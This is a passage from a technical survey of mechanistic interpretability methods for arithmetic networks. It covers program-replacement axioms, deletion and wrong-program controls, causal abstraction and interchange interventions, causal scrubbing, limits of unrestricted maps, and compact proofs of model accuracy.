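Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be made true. They gave each clause in the program's first stage a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, which spoils about one formula in ten. The component axioms gave the same results as before for the later stages. But the rate at which replacing the first two stages changed the network's answer rose from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. (These rates, like all their values of $\epsilon$, are upper limits with 95 per cent confidence.)

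A program can preserve a network's answers while describing its internal state badly. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of 34 neurons in the same transformer. The simpler one disagreed with the neurons' state on 31 per cent of formulas and the more detailed one on 18 per cent. But when each description replaced the neurons, the simpler one changed only 0.3 per cent of the network's answers and the detailed one 1.3 per cent. A researcher who checked only the answers would have picked the description that fits the neurons less well.

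The translators also need checking, because they can perform part of the computation themselves. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but they had to set each active neuron to 2 to make these swaps succeed. Without this increase, installing the detailed description changed up to 25 per cent of the answers. Allowing only linear translators limits the problem. If the network stores $1/x$ where the program has $x$, an unrestricted translator can compute the reciprocal, but a linear one can match it at no more than two points. The restriction is especially useful for modular addition, because a linear map cannot turn waves in $a$ and $b$ into waves in $a+b$.

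### The axioms applied to modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues divided the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found into three stages. First, the embedding represents each number as waves. Then attention and the input layer of the MLP produce the waves in $a+b$. Finally, the remaining weights score the candidate answers.

The translators were linear maps fitted on the network's original training pairs. The program's values are continuous and will almost never equal the network's exactly, so the first two axioms need a rule for when two values count as the same. After the first stage, Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to three decimal places. After the second, they treated two sets of values as the same if swapping them changed neither the network's answer nor the program's.

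With these rules, the interpretation satisfied all four axioms with $\epsilon = 0.000335$. There were no mismatches, but $\epsilon$ isn't zero because a finite test cannot exclude rare failures. If $n$ random tests produce no mismatch, the upper limit on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. Here $n$ is roughly 8,940 pairs, the 70 per cent that Nanda and colleagues had held out from training. The result adds to the original evidence because the 2023 paper compared and replaced components one at a time and did not test whether errors build up from stage to stage.

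Palumbo and colleagues got a very different result with simpler rules. When they rounded the values after the second stage to one decimal place, $\epsilon$ for prefix and component equivalence was 1, so the network and the program disagreed on essentially every pair. They warn that the interpretation does not fully capture the model's behaviour.

In the original analysis, the predicted waves left 2 to 7 per cent of the variance unexplained along each of the ten directions. A cosine has a variance of one half over a full cycle, so the typical error is roughly 0.10 to 0.19. That is at least as large as the rounding step, and all ten numbers have to match at once. The failure is therefore compatible with the Fourier account, but it shows that the network's intermediate values only approximate the program's.

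Because the more lenient rule defines "the same" by the effect on the answer, the equivalence axioms add little to the replaceability axioms for the second stage. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of rule limits what can be learned about internal behaviour. The second stage also combines attention with part of the MLP, so the test cannot show which of them does the multiplying, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. The case study does provide good evidence that the later layers work from waves in $a+b$, and that the program's waves can replace the network's own.

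### Would deleting the part do just as well?

A swap can succeed because the network did not need the replaced part. Suppose a researcher replaces the left path of the redundant adder with a program that gives every number the same score. The right path still produces every sum correctly, so the useless program passes. Palumbo and colleagues discuss this problem and sketch an axiom that covers replacing any set of parts at once, but nobody can check it efficiently in its present form.

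A safeguard that takes less work is to compare the effect of swapping in the program with the effect of deleting the circuit. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) made this comparison in language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had another language model write Python programs that predict, from the text alone, where an attention head will attend. They then replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, without retraining, and left unchanged the weights that determine what each head copies. Doing this to a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent.

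They repeated the swaps with two controls, one that deleted the heads' contributions and one that installed programs of the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule in a head that mostly attends to the first word. Wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the right programs look excellent if compared only with them.

The programs had a much smaller advantage over deleting the heads. On perplexity, they beat deletion at every level in two of the three models, but in TinyLlama they did no better until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. On question-answering tests, programs and deletion gave almost the same results up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues think that the heads they replaced first, which their programs predicted best, contribute little to the model.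 The programs did do better than deletion on the heads replaced later.

The deletion control tests whether the network needs anything in that place, and the wrong-program control tests whether it matters what is put there. The results can differ because a network can add correctly without a particular head but make many errors when that head sends a wrong signal.

### Retraining around an installed program

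Somani's punctuation experiments test replacement in particular detail. The small transformer has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double, or close a bracket with the right type. Somani installed "program heads", in which a short fixed rule about symbols and positions determines where the head attends, while ordinary weights still determine what it copies.

Somani then used a solver, software that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample, to check four properties over a fixed list of inputs:

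- Functional equivalence: the circuit makes the same choice as a reference program on every input. An adding circuit would have to give the program's answer for every pair.
- Invariance: irrelevant changes to the input leave the choice the same. The words inside the quotation should not matter, just as the order of the numbers should not matter in 3 + 5.
- Edge necessity: for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one input on which deleting it changes the choice.
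- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every final activation shifts by up to $\epsilon$, here a distance and not a failure rate.

In a network without a final rescaling step, if the chosen answer $y$ leads a rival $c$ by $m$, the choice is safe from that rival exactly when $m > \epsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_c\rVert_1$, where $u_y$ and $u_c$ are the two answers' output weights. The right-hand side is the most that the lead can shrink when each final activation shifts by at most $\epsilon$.

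Small circuits with program heads eventually passed all four checks, but Somani needed several attempts to stop the network from learning to bypass the programs during retraining. When Somani changed the training objective so that each program head mattered individually, the mechanism moved to another head further downstream. The programs produced the behaviour only after Somani penalised both kinds of bypass and replaced that downstream head with a program too.

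The same thing seemed to happen in a model the size of GPT-2, tested on 1,280 quotation prompts. After retraining, the model made every choice correctly, even with both program heads deleted. Before any program was installed, deleting the two original heads had left 1,256 choices correct, so most of the detour around them already existed. When Somani installed the programs without any retraining, the model made 1,257 choices correctly (98 per cent), one more than with the heads deleted.

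Somani's remedy, freezing the other weights, works because the weights still being trained have no effect once the program heads are deleted. Deleting the heads therefore gives exactly the same model before and after training, so training cannot have built a new route around the programs. Adjusting two numbers, the output strength of each program head, was enough to get all 1,280 choices right. The old route around the programs remained, so the full model still got 1,256 right without them.

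Somani found that one of the two program heads was unnecessary and removed it from the circuit. The final version has three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from there to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output. It passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts. The detour is not available within this circuit, so deleting the remaining program head leaves only half the choices correct, the same as guessing.

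The proof covers a rebuilt model, so it doesn't show that the unmodified model contains a circuit with three connections. Before installing any programs, Somani had already changed the attention and activation functions and removed the rescaling steps. The solver also found that the program fails on an input outside the list. The bracket task requires the same procedure with different symbols, but the only circuit for it that was exact on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads, and Somani did not attempt a proof. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

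Installing an adding program in a network and freezing everything else can produce a network that provably adds by that program. To claim that the original network already added that way, one must show that it still adds when the program replaces the circuit, without any retraining.

### A replacement test for an adder

These studies suggest a protocol for a network trained on addition modulo 113. Before the test, the researcher chooses which part of the network to replace and the program that will replace it, and fits linear translators on the training pairs only. The test has five steps.

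1. Install the program, change no other weight, and run all 12,769 pairs.
2. Compare all 113 output scores for each pair with those of the original network.
3. Compare the errors: the altered network should fail on the same pairs and give the same wrong answers.
4. Delete the part instead of replacing it, and run the pairs again.
5. Install a program of the same form that computes something else.

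Running every pair removes any doubt about rare failures, but agreement on the answers is still weak evidence. Take a network with $p=7$ that uses the Pizza at a single frequency, and replace its computation with the Clock. Both methods give the highest score to the right answer for all 49 pairs, but the scores themselves differ. For 4 + 4, the right answer leads by 0.38 under both methods. For 2 + 6, it leads by 0.38 under the Clock but by only 0.08 under the Pizza. Even if the translator rescales the Clock's scores as well as possible, they don't account for about 18 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

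Loss is not a good substitute for comparing scores. A researcher might calculate how much of the damage from deletion the program repairs:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Deleting the ten key directions in Nanda and colleagues' network raised the loss to 5.27. If a program replaced the circuit and the loss was 0.05, $R$ would be 0.99, even though the loss would be about 200,000 times that of the original network.

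A network that adds perfectly makes no errors to learn from, but researchers can test it earlier in training or after weakening it. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their constant-attention network to a single circle, for example, it got most sums wrong. A Clock program in its place would get many of those sums right, which should count against the program as an explanation of the network.

In the deletion control, a network that depends entirely on the replaced part should get only about one answer in 113 right. If it still adds well, another part can do the same job, and the researcher must replace both together before drawing a conclusion about either.

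The wrong program could compute $a-b$. If the later layers use the program's output, the network should now subtract; if it goes on adding, it is not relying on the program. The researcher has to compare the answers with $a-b$, because accuracy on addition would not distinguish subtraction from guessing. Since $a-b$ equals $a+b$ only when $b=0$, a network that subtracted perfectly would get 113 of the 12,769 sums right, as many as expected from guessing.

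Much of this evidence already exists for Nanda and colleagues' network. It comes from their own replacements and deletions and from tests by Palumbo and colleagues. Neither group installed a deliberately wrong program.

Multi-digit addition has too many pairs to test them all, and random samples contain few long carries. In a five-digit sum, a carry from the units passes through four columns that each add up to nine about 45 times in a million, so a program that failed only on such sums would pass a test of 10,000 random ones nearly two times in three. Tests should therefore include sums chosen for their long carries. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* also provides a useful control. A five-digit model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers kept only the 48 nodes they had identified and averaged out the other 104, but none when they kept 48 nodes chosen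 at random.

### Calculators built into language models

In November 2026, researchers described language models that contain a calculator whose mechanism is known because an AI agent wrote it. The work builds on *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which found that leading language models can directly read and write the weights of other networks. For example, GPT-6 Astra looked at a network's 17,253 weights and identified which video game the network had been trained to play. The model also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch.

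In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code write small modules and attach them to language models whose own weights stayed frozen. One module, a calculator, is an exact program compiled into weights. It raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100 per cent. Each module stays off until it is needed, and while it is off, the model's computation is bit-for-bit identical to the original. The model with the calculator off therefore serves as a deletion control. It can hardly do these multiplications, so the success must come from the module.

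Such a model contains an arithmetic circuit even by a strict definition, but this doesn't show how the language model calculates on its own. For research on addition circuits, the model is mainly useful as a test case. A method meant to find and replace circuits should be able to find the calculator, and replacing the calculator with the program the agent compiled it from should leave the results unchanged.

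Understanding the module does not mean understanding everything around it. To move a module to another language model, Papailiopoulos had to refit its input and output connections, which do the same job as the translators in the axioms. In some experiments, Papailiopoulos also kept training the models with their modules attached, and the models learned when to use a faulty module and when to switch it off. After such training, the calculator's code still shows how it computes a result, but no longer shows when the model relies on the calculator.

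## Does the explanation predict what happens when internal states are changed?

Networks that add correctly give the same outputs, even if they use different methods. For 47 + 38, a network that carries from column to column, one that keeps the sum as a single number and one that looks up memorised answers all output 85. To tell these methods apart, researchers need to examine either the network's mistakes or how it responds when its internal states are changed.

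A researcher can study a network's mistakes just by choosing the right inputs. Quirke and Barez, for example, worked out that a three-column rule would fail on long cascades of carries, and their network did fail on them. But a network that adds perfectly makes no mistakes to study. Changing an input also changes everything that depends on it. If 47 + 38 becomes 41 + 38, the units column adds up to 9 instead of 15, the carry disappears, and the tens digit of the answer falls from 8 to 7. The researcher cannot tell from this whether the network computed a carry or went straight from the digits to the answer.

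Changing an internal state can distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answer to every sum. For example, an experimenter can set the carry to 0 while the units digits are still 7 and 8, a combination that no input produces. The two algorithms may then give different outputs.

### Importing a carry from another sum

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. Each model has variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing the carry at 0.

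Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and a second map $\omega$ pairs each intervention $i$ on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on the requirement that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

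for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In other words, changing the carry in the network and translating the result must give the same values as changing the carry in the algorithm.

A network rarely keeps a carry in dedicated neurons, so Geiger and colleagues allow a change of coordinates before the translation. They cite a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they did find the steps after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

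The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on another input. For example, the base input might be 47 + 38 and the source input 21 + 16. The researcher runs the network on the source, copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry, and inserts them into the run on the base. In the source, 1 + 6 = 7, so the carry is 0. With that carry, the column algorithm computes 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 for the tens and still writes 5 for the units, so it predicts 75.

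Other answers are informative too, because these two sums give a different result for each combination of values that the patch might have moved.

| Answer | What the patch probably moved |
|---|---|
| 75 | The carry alone |
| 85 | Nothing that later layers used |
| 87 | The units digit of the answer |
| 77 | The units digit and the carry |
| 45 | The sum of the tens digits, before the carry |
| 35 | The finished tens digit |
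| 47 | The sum of the tens digits and the units digit, but not the carry |
| 37 | The whole answer |
| Any other number | None of these; the patch may have disrupted the computation |

The experiment should also work in reverse. Importing the carry from 47 + 38 into 21 + 16 should change 37 to 47.

Some pairs of sums are less useful. If the source is 40 + 35, its carry is again 0 and the algorithm again predicts 75. But 75 is also the source's own answer, so a patch that copied the whole answer instead of only the carry would also pass.

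Researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use it to score proposed locations for a variable. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\bigl[\,N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)\,\bigr].$$

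Here $N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ when the activations $\Pi$ are set to their values on $c$, and $H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer to $b$ when its variable $X$ is set to its value on $c$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

The score means little without a baseline. Two random pairs of digits have the same carry about half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50 per cent on random pairs.

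### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a complementary test, which exchanges internal states that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right and checks whether the network performs as well as before. An interchange intervention typically swaps in a state representing a different value and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head passes on only the carry from the units. While the network computes 47 + 38, the researcher can replace this head's output with its output on 29 + 56, which also has a carry, and the answer should still be 85. If a part plays no role in the hypothesis, the researcher can replace its output with its output on any random sum. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once, so a single run can mix activations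 from dozens of inputs. The result is one score for the whole hypothesis:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the network's loss when someone randomly reassigns the correct answers.

Redwood Research tested three claims about how a small transformer recognises balanced brackets. The first claim recovered 88 per cent of the model's performance when tested with the second and 84 per cent when tested with the third, but all three together recovered only 72 per cent. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements of internal states, so there are more ways for it to fail. In a two-layer language model, the simple account of induction heads recovered 35 per cent of performance, and an account with several additional pathways recovered 86 per cent.

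One author later admitted not really knowing what such percentages mean, and welcomed the results mainly because they had persuaded the group to stop looking for faithful explanations. A researcher who applied the method to the published account of modular addition reported a better result, writing in the discussion below the post that the account held up quite well. The task suits causal scrubbing, which swaps two states only if the hypothesis gives them exactly the same value. Each sum modulo $p$ comes from $p$ different pairs, so exact matches are easy to find.

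A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Suppose someone claims that, in a network with $p=7$ that uses the Pizza algorithm on a single circle, the midpoint of the two inputs carries only their sum. Scrubbing would exchange midpoints between pairs with the same sum. Giving 4 + 4 the midpoint of 2 + 6 shrinks the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 0.08, so the midpoint must carry something besides the sum. But the opposite exchange raises the lead by the same amount, so the expected loss over all pairs does not change. Finding the mistake requires comparing the scores for each pair separately.

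### Attempts to move a carry

Finding a carry in a network's activations is far easier than showing that the network uses it. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a transformer with three blocks and 599,296 parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Linear probes decoded the answer's digits perfectly from the activations just before the network output them, even on sums not used to train the probes. They decoded the carries almost perfectly.

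The post's author patched activations from one sum into another and found that patching some attention components changed the answer in strong and specific ways. The author then froze the list of candidate mechanisms and tested them on untouched data. To pass, a mechanism had to work in both directions and leave unrelated digits of the answer alone, and the author compared it with controls. Some candidates passed, but others failed on the new sums despite fitting the arithmetic well on the sums used to find them.

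Freezing the list of candidates guards against false positives. If a useless component passes a test one time in twenty, a search through 200 of them will turn up about ten apparent mechanisms. The author does not say how many candidates failed, so the experiment is more useful for showing the method than for estimating how often such explanations fail.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, had more success moving a carry, although their network multiplies four-digit numbers. Long multiplication also adds columns, but the carries can reach 30. If $S$ is the sum of the digit products in a column and $\gamma$ is the incoming carry, the answer digit is $(S+\gamma) \bmod 10$. The network has six blocks and 4.8 million parameters. With a space between digits, the best of three training runs got 89 per cent of products right, while a single run without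 spaces got 1 per cent. The network computes each answer digit at the space before it, where the activations form a ring and the angle around it indicates the carry.

To test whether the network uses this ring, Satariyan and colleagues copied the activations at that space from one multiplication into another. They matched the multiplications so that $S$ was almost always identical and only the carry differed. For a middle column, they replaced a carry of 10 with a carry of 5. If $S$ is 62, for example, the digit should change from 2 to 7. The digit changed as predicted in 46 per cent of cases when they copied the activations after the third block, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. They treat copying after the last block only as a check, because the activations there determine the digit by themselves, so copying them copies the answer.

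With other differences between the two carries, the digit in this column shifted by the right amount in at least 95 per cent of cases. In three other columns, the shift was only partial. For two of these, the carry seems to form first at the neighbouring space, where the network also needs it, and to reach its own space later.

Satariyan and colleagues point out that matching $S$ across the two multiplications leaves it unclear whether the patch moved the carry $\gamma$ or the finished total $S+\gamma$. If $S$ is 62 and the source's carry is 5, both possibilities give a total of 67 and a digit of 7. A source with an $S$ of 64 and a carry of 5 would separate them. Moving the carry would give 62 + 5 = 67 and a digit of 7, while moving the total would give 69 and a digit of 9.

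Changing a carry proved much harder in a general-purpose language model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines an early and a final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, as they write out their reasoning for sums of up to six digits. Probes applied to the activations at the end of the question identified incoming carries correctly 71 per cent of the time in the early version and 74 per cent in the final one, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction to the value typical of the opposite carry favoured the answer with the changed carry no more than equally large shifts in random directions did.

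A probe's direction may be too simple, so the author also used distributed alignment search to learn a whole subspace that could be exchanged between sums. The search was trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums in which the carry into one column differed but the carry out of it did not. For example, 3 + 4 in the tens column makes 7 without an incoming carry and 8 with one, and carries nothing in either case. A successful exchange would change exactly one digit of the answer. The learned subspace took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but on 64 new pairs, exchanging it produced the predicted answer once in the early version and eight times in the final one (1.6 and 12.5 per cent). Copying all the activations for the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer in 64 new pairs.

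### Why a failed exchange does not rule out a carry

No successes in 64 attempts means, with 95 per cent confidence, that this patch works less than 5 per cent of the time on such sums. The result does not show how well a different patch would work. The model might hold the carry in several places, like the redundant adder with its two paths. Replacing only one copy in 47 + 38 would then leave the answer at 85 even though the network carries. A model that writes out its reasoning may have another copy in the text, because later steps can read the carry from there once it is written.

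The carry might also be spread over more tokens or layers than the patch covered, or stored in a way that no linear subspace captures. The search may have missed a good subspace. An exchange also creates combinations that never occur in training, such as a carry of 0 next to the digits 7 and 8, and later layers may not respond to them as the algorithm would.

Alternatively, the model may have no carry, like Primozic's network, which adds binary numbers perfectly without one. The study's author concludes that the null results cannot show whether the carry is spread out or non-linear, the intervention was badly chosen, or the model does not use carries. These results would be more informative if the same search, with the same amount of data, had succeeded on a network known to contain a carry.

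### Matching any algorithm to any network

An exchange can also succeed when the network does not use the proposed algorithm. In the subspace patching illusion, for example, a patch produces the expected answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result about causal abstraction. They show that if researchers place no limits on the map between network and algorithm, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

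1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sums or sentences can.
2. Every layer keeps all inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one set of activations that leads the network to give it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair them with the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

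Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks, though they note that the second and third can fail in some settings.

Suppose such a map is applied to a network that has memorised all sums of two-digit numbers and does not compute a carry. The activations for 47 + 38 differ from those for every other sum, so the map can identify the sum from them, calculate that the carry is 1 and store this in a separate coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the map can convert the result back into activations close to those for 40 + 35, which lead the network to output 75. The exchange then succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, computes the carry.

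Such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on the sentences about two people in which a language model has to supply the right name. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, and over 80 per cent on a small untrained network for the task of comparing two pairs. An untrained network has no learned algorithm to find, so these scores must come from the maps.

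Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, a perfect match is uninformative. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who attacked simple theories of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation on the grounds that loose enough mappings make implementation trivial.

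### Keeping the map from doing the work

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they have much less capacity to compute a carry themselves. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. During a language model's training, the best linear map improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the names, whereas their most complex map was almost perfect from the start. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for preferring them. Linear maps can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store the order of symbols in the size of their activations, and a linear map cannot separate out that order.

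Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map connects to it, because the map lets a researcher control the network. But they argue that not every such map explains the network. An explanation should help predict what the network will do in untested cases, and a map that depends on a list of known cases does not.

A direct test is to try the explanation on interventions that were not used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so holding out random examples is not enough. For an adding network, a researcher could fit the map without any sums that have a 7 in the units column, then check whether it can still be used to change the carry in 47 + 38.

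Researchers can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map scores 80 per cent there too, the same score on the trained network is no evidence of a carry. However, the difference between the two scores does not reliably measure how much the network has learned. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest language models scored lower after training than before it, perhaps because training had made the necessary information harder to reach.

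Another way to get a good score is to choose convenient pairs of inputs. Mueller and colleagues prevent this in MIB by fixing which counterfactual inputs go with each base input, and they calculate the final scores on a private test set. For two-digit addition, half the pairs are random. In the other half, replacing the base's carry with the source's always changes the answer, as when the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The algorithm then predicts 82 instead of 92. Since 82 is also the source's answer, a patch that copied the whole answer would pass on this pair, but it would fail on nearly all the random ones.

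On this mixture, a patch that did nothing would score about 25 per cent, and one that always copied the source's answer could reach about 50 per cent if all the designed pairs resembled this one. The best methods scored 44 per cent on the language model Gemma-2 and 65 per cent on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues regard the first score as chance level and call the second only a faint sign of success. They excluded all sums the models got wrong, so the benchmark does not test whether the column algorithm predicts the models' mistakes.

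Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry, or may store it non-linearly. The first possibility fits the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, which represent the sum on several circles at once and need no carry. The second is a reason to try more flexible maps. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition based on MIB, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that methods using low-dimensional and non-linear projections were significantly better at locating variables. If such a method moves the carry in Llama-3.1, researchers will have to try it on a copy of the model with random weights before concluding that Llama-3.1 carries.

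## How much of the network must the explanation account for?

A researcher can locate a circuit, describe its algorithm and predict the effects of interventions without knowing how every part works. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer of their modular-addition transformer takes in waves in $a$ and $b$ and outputs waves in $a+b$, but they did not explain how the neurons do this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains much of this step for a simpler kind of transformer.

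### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues studied transformers with constant attention trained on addition modulo 59, the design in which Zhong and colleagues had found the Pizza. Most of the 512 MLP neurons in their main example follow a single frequency $k$. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, a neuron with phase $\phi$ receives roughly

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right).$$

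It sets negative values to zero and changes the score of each answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(wc+2\phi)$. The output phase is twice the input phase, as in the network of He and colleagues.

The first factor is the same for every neuron of a frequency, so it can wait. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their contributions would add up to an integral, the area under a curve. Let $\theta = w(a+b)/2+\phi$ and $\delta = w(a+b-c)$. Then $wc+2\phi = 2\theta-\delta$, and the integral is

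$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max(0,\cos\theta)\cos(2\theta-\delta)\,d\theta = \cos\delta\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first step splits $\cos(2\theta-\delta)$ into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels because the neuron's output is the same at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Putting the first factor back gives the Pizza's score, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$, times a constant. The absolute value appears because a negative factor activates the neurons on the opposite side of the circle, which leaves the integral unchanged.

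A real network has a limited number of neurons, so each one acts as a rectangle under the curve. The neuron's weights determine the rectangle's width, and its phase determines the rectangle's position. With only four neurons, at phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the score of the answer 0 is $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ with $t=w(a+b)/2$, which is the rough formula Zhong and colleagues gave for doubling an angle. Adding neurons at the phases in between makes the doubling more accurate.

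In the main example, which had four key frequencies, the sum over real neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues measured this by trying every case, which requires no understanding of the layer. They therefore also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on all pairs of inputs. This limit was between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. It is informative, because an explanation that predicted nothing would have an error of 100 per cent, but it is at least ten times the true error. To derive it, they assumed that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere. In the network, stretches with too many rectangles lie next to stretches with too few, so the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues knew no way to calculate by how much without a lot of computation.

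Looking inside the layer also changed the account of the algorithm. Although the integral gives the Pizza formula, the Clock formula fitted the network's full output better, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against the Pizza's 86 per cent. Much of the difference comes from a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. This wave increases the right answer's lead when $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had found a much better fit for the Pizza, but they had first reduced the embedding to a single circle, which removes any second wave.

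The account is still incomplete. Its error limits cover the main wave but not the second wave, the layer's biases or the information that bypasses the layer, so they guarantee nothing about the network's final answers. The pattern was also less consistent in some other networks. Of 151 trained from different random seeds, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. Among those 100, the integration error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

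### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of judging an explanation by the guarantees it makes possible. They write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Their argument and a record of the program's run together prove that the network is at least that accurate. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. These proofs apply to the trained network itself, whereas Somani's solver checks applied to a rebuilt model.

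Two such proofs require no understanding of the network. A program can try every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, or it can return a lower bound of 0, which is always true but useless. If researchers understand the network, they should be able to do better than a compromise between the two, by proving a high accuracy with little computation.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, the researchers could prove that a network that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, is also right on the sequences that mix them. This makes the number of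 cases to check proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. Proofs that need less computation also use the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. They check fewer combinations and assume the worst case for the rest.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Consider fewer combinations, assume the worst about the rest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
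| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Each further reduction in operations lowers the guaranteed accuracy by much more. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the explanation, since among proofs of the same type it was higher for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely.

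Small errors are the main obstacle. The head's attention depends on a product of several weight matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the whole product well. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, each error was also small, but they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude above the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Similarly, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in a neural network.

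A computer can quickly check every pair of inputs to a network that adds modulo 113, so a compact proof of the network's accuracy serves only to measure how well we understand it. Ten-digit addition has too many pairs to check, so a guarantee of accuracy has to rest on some knowledge of how the network works.

### Two incomplete explanations of the same networks

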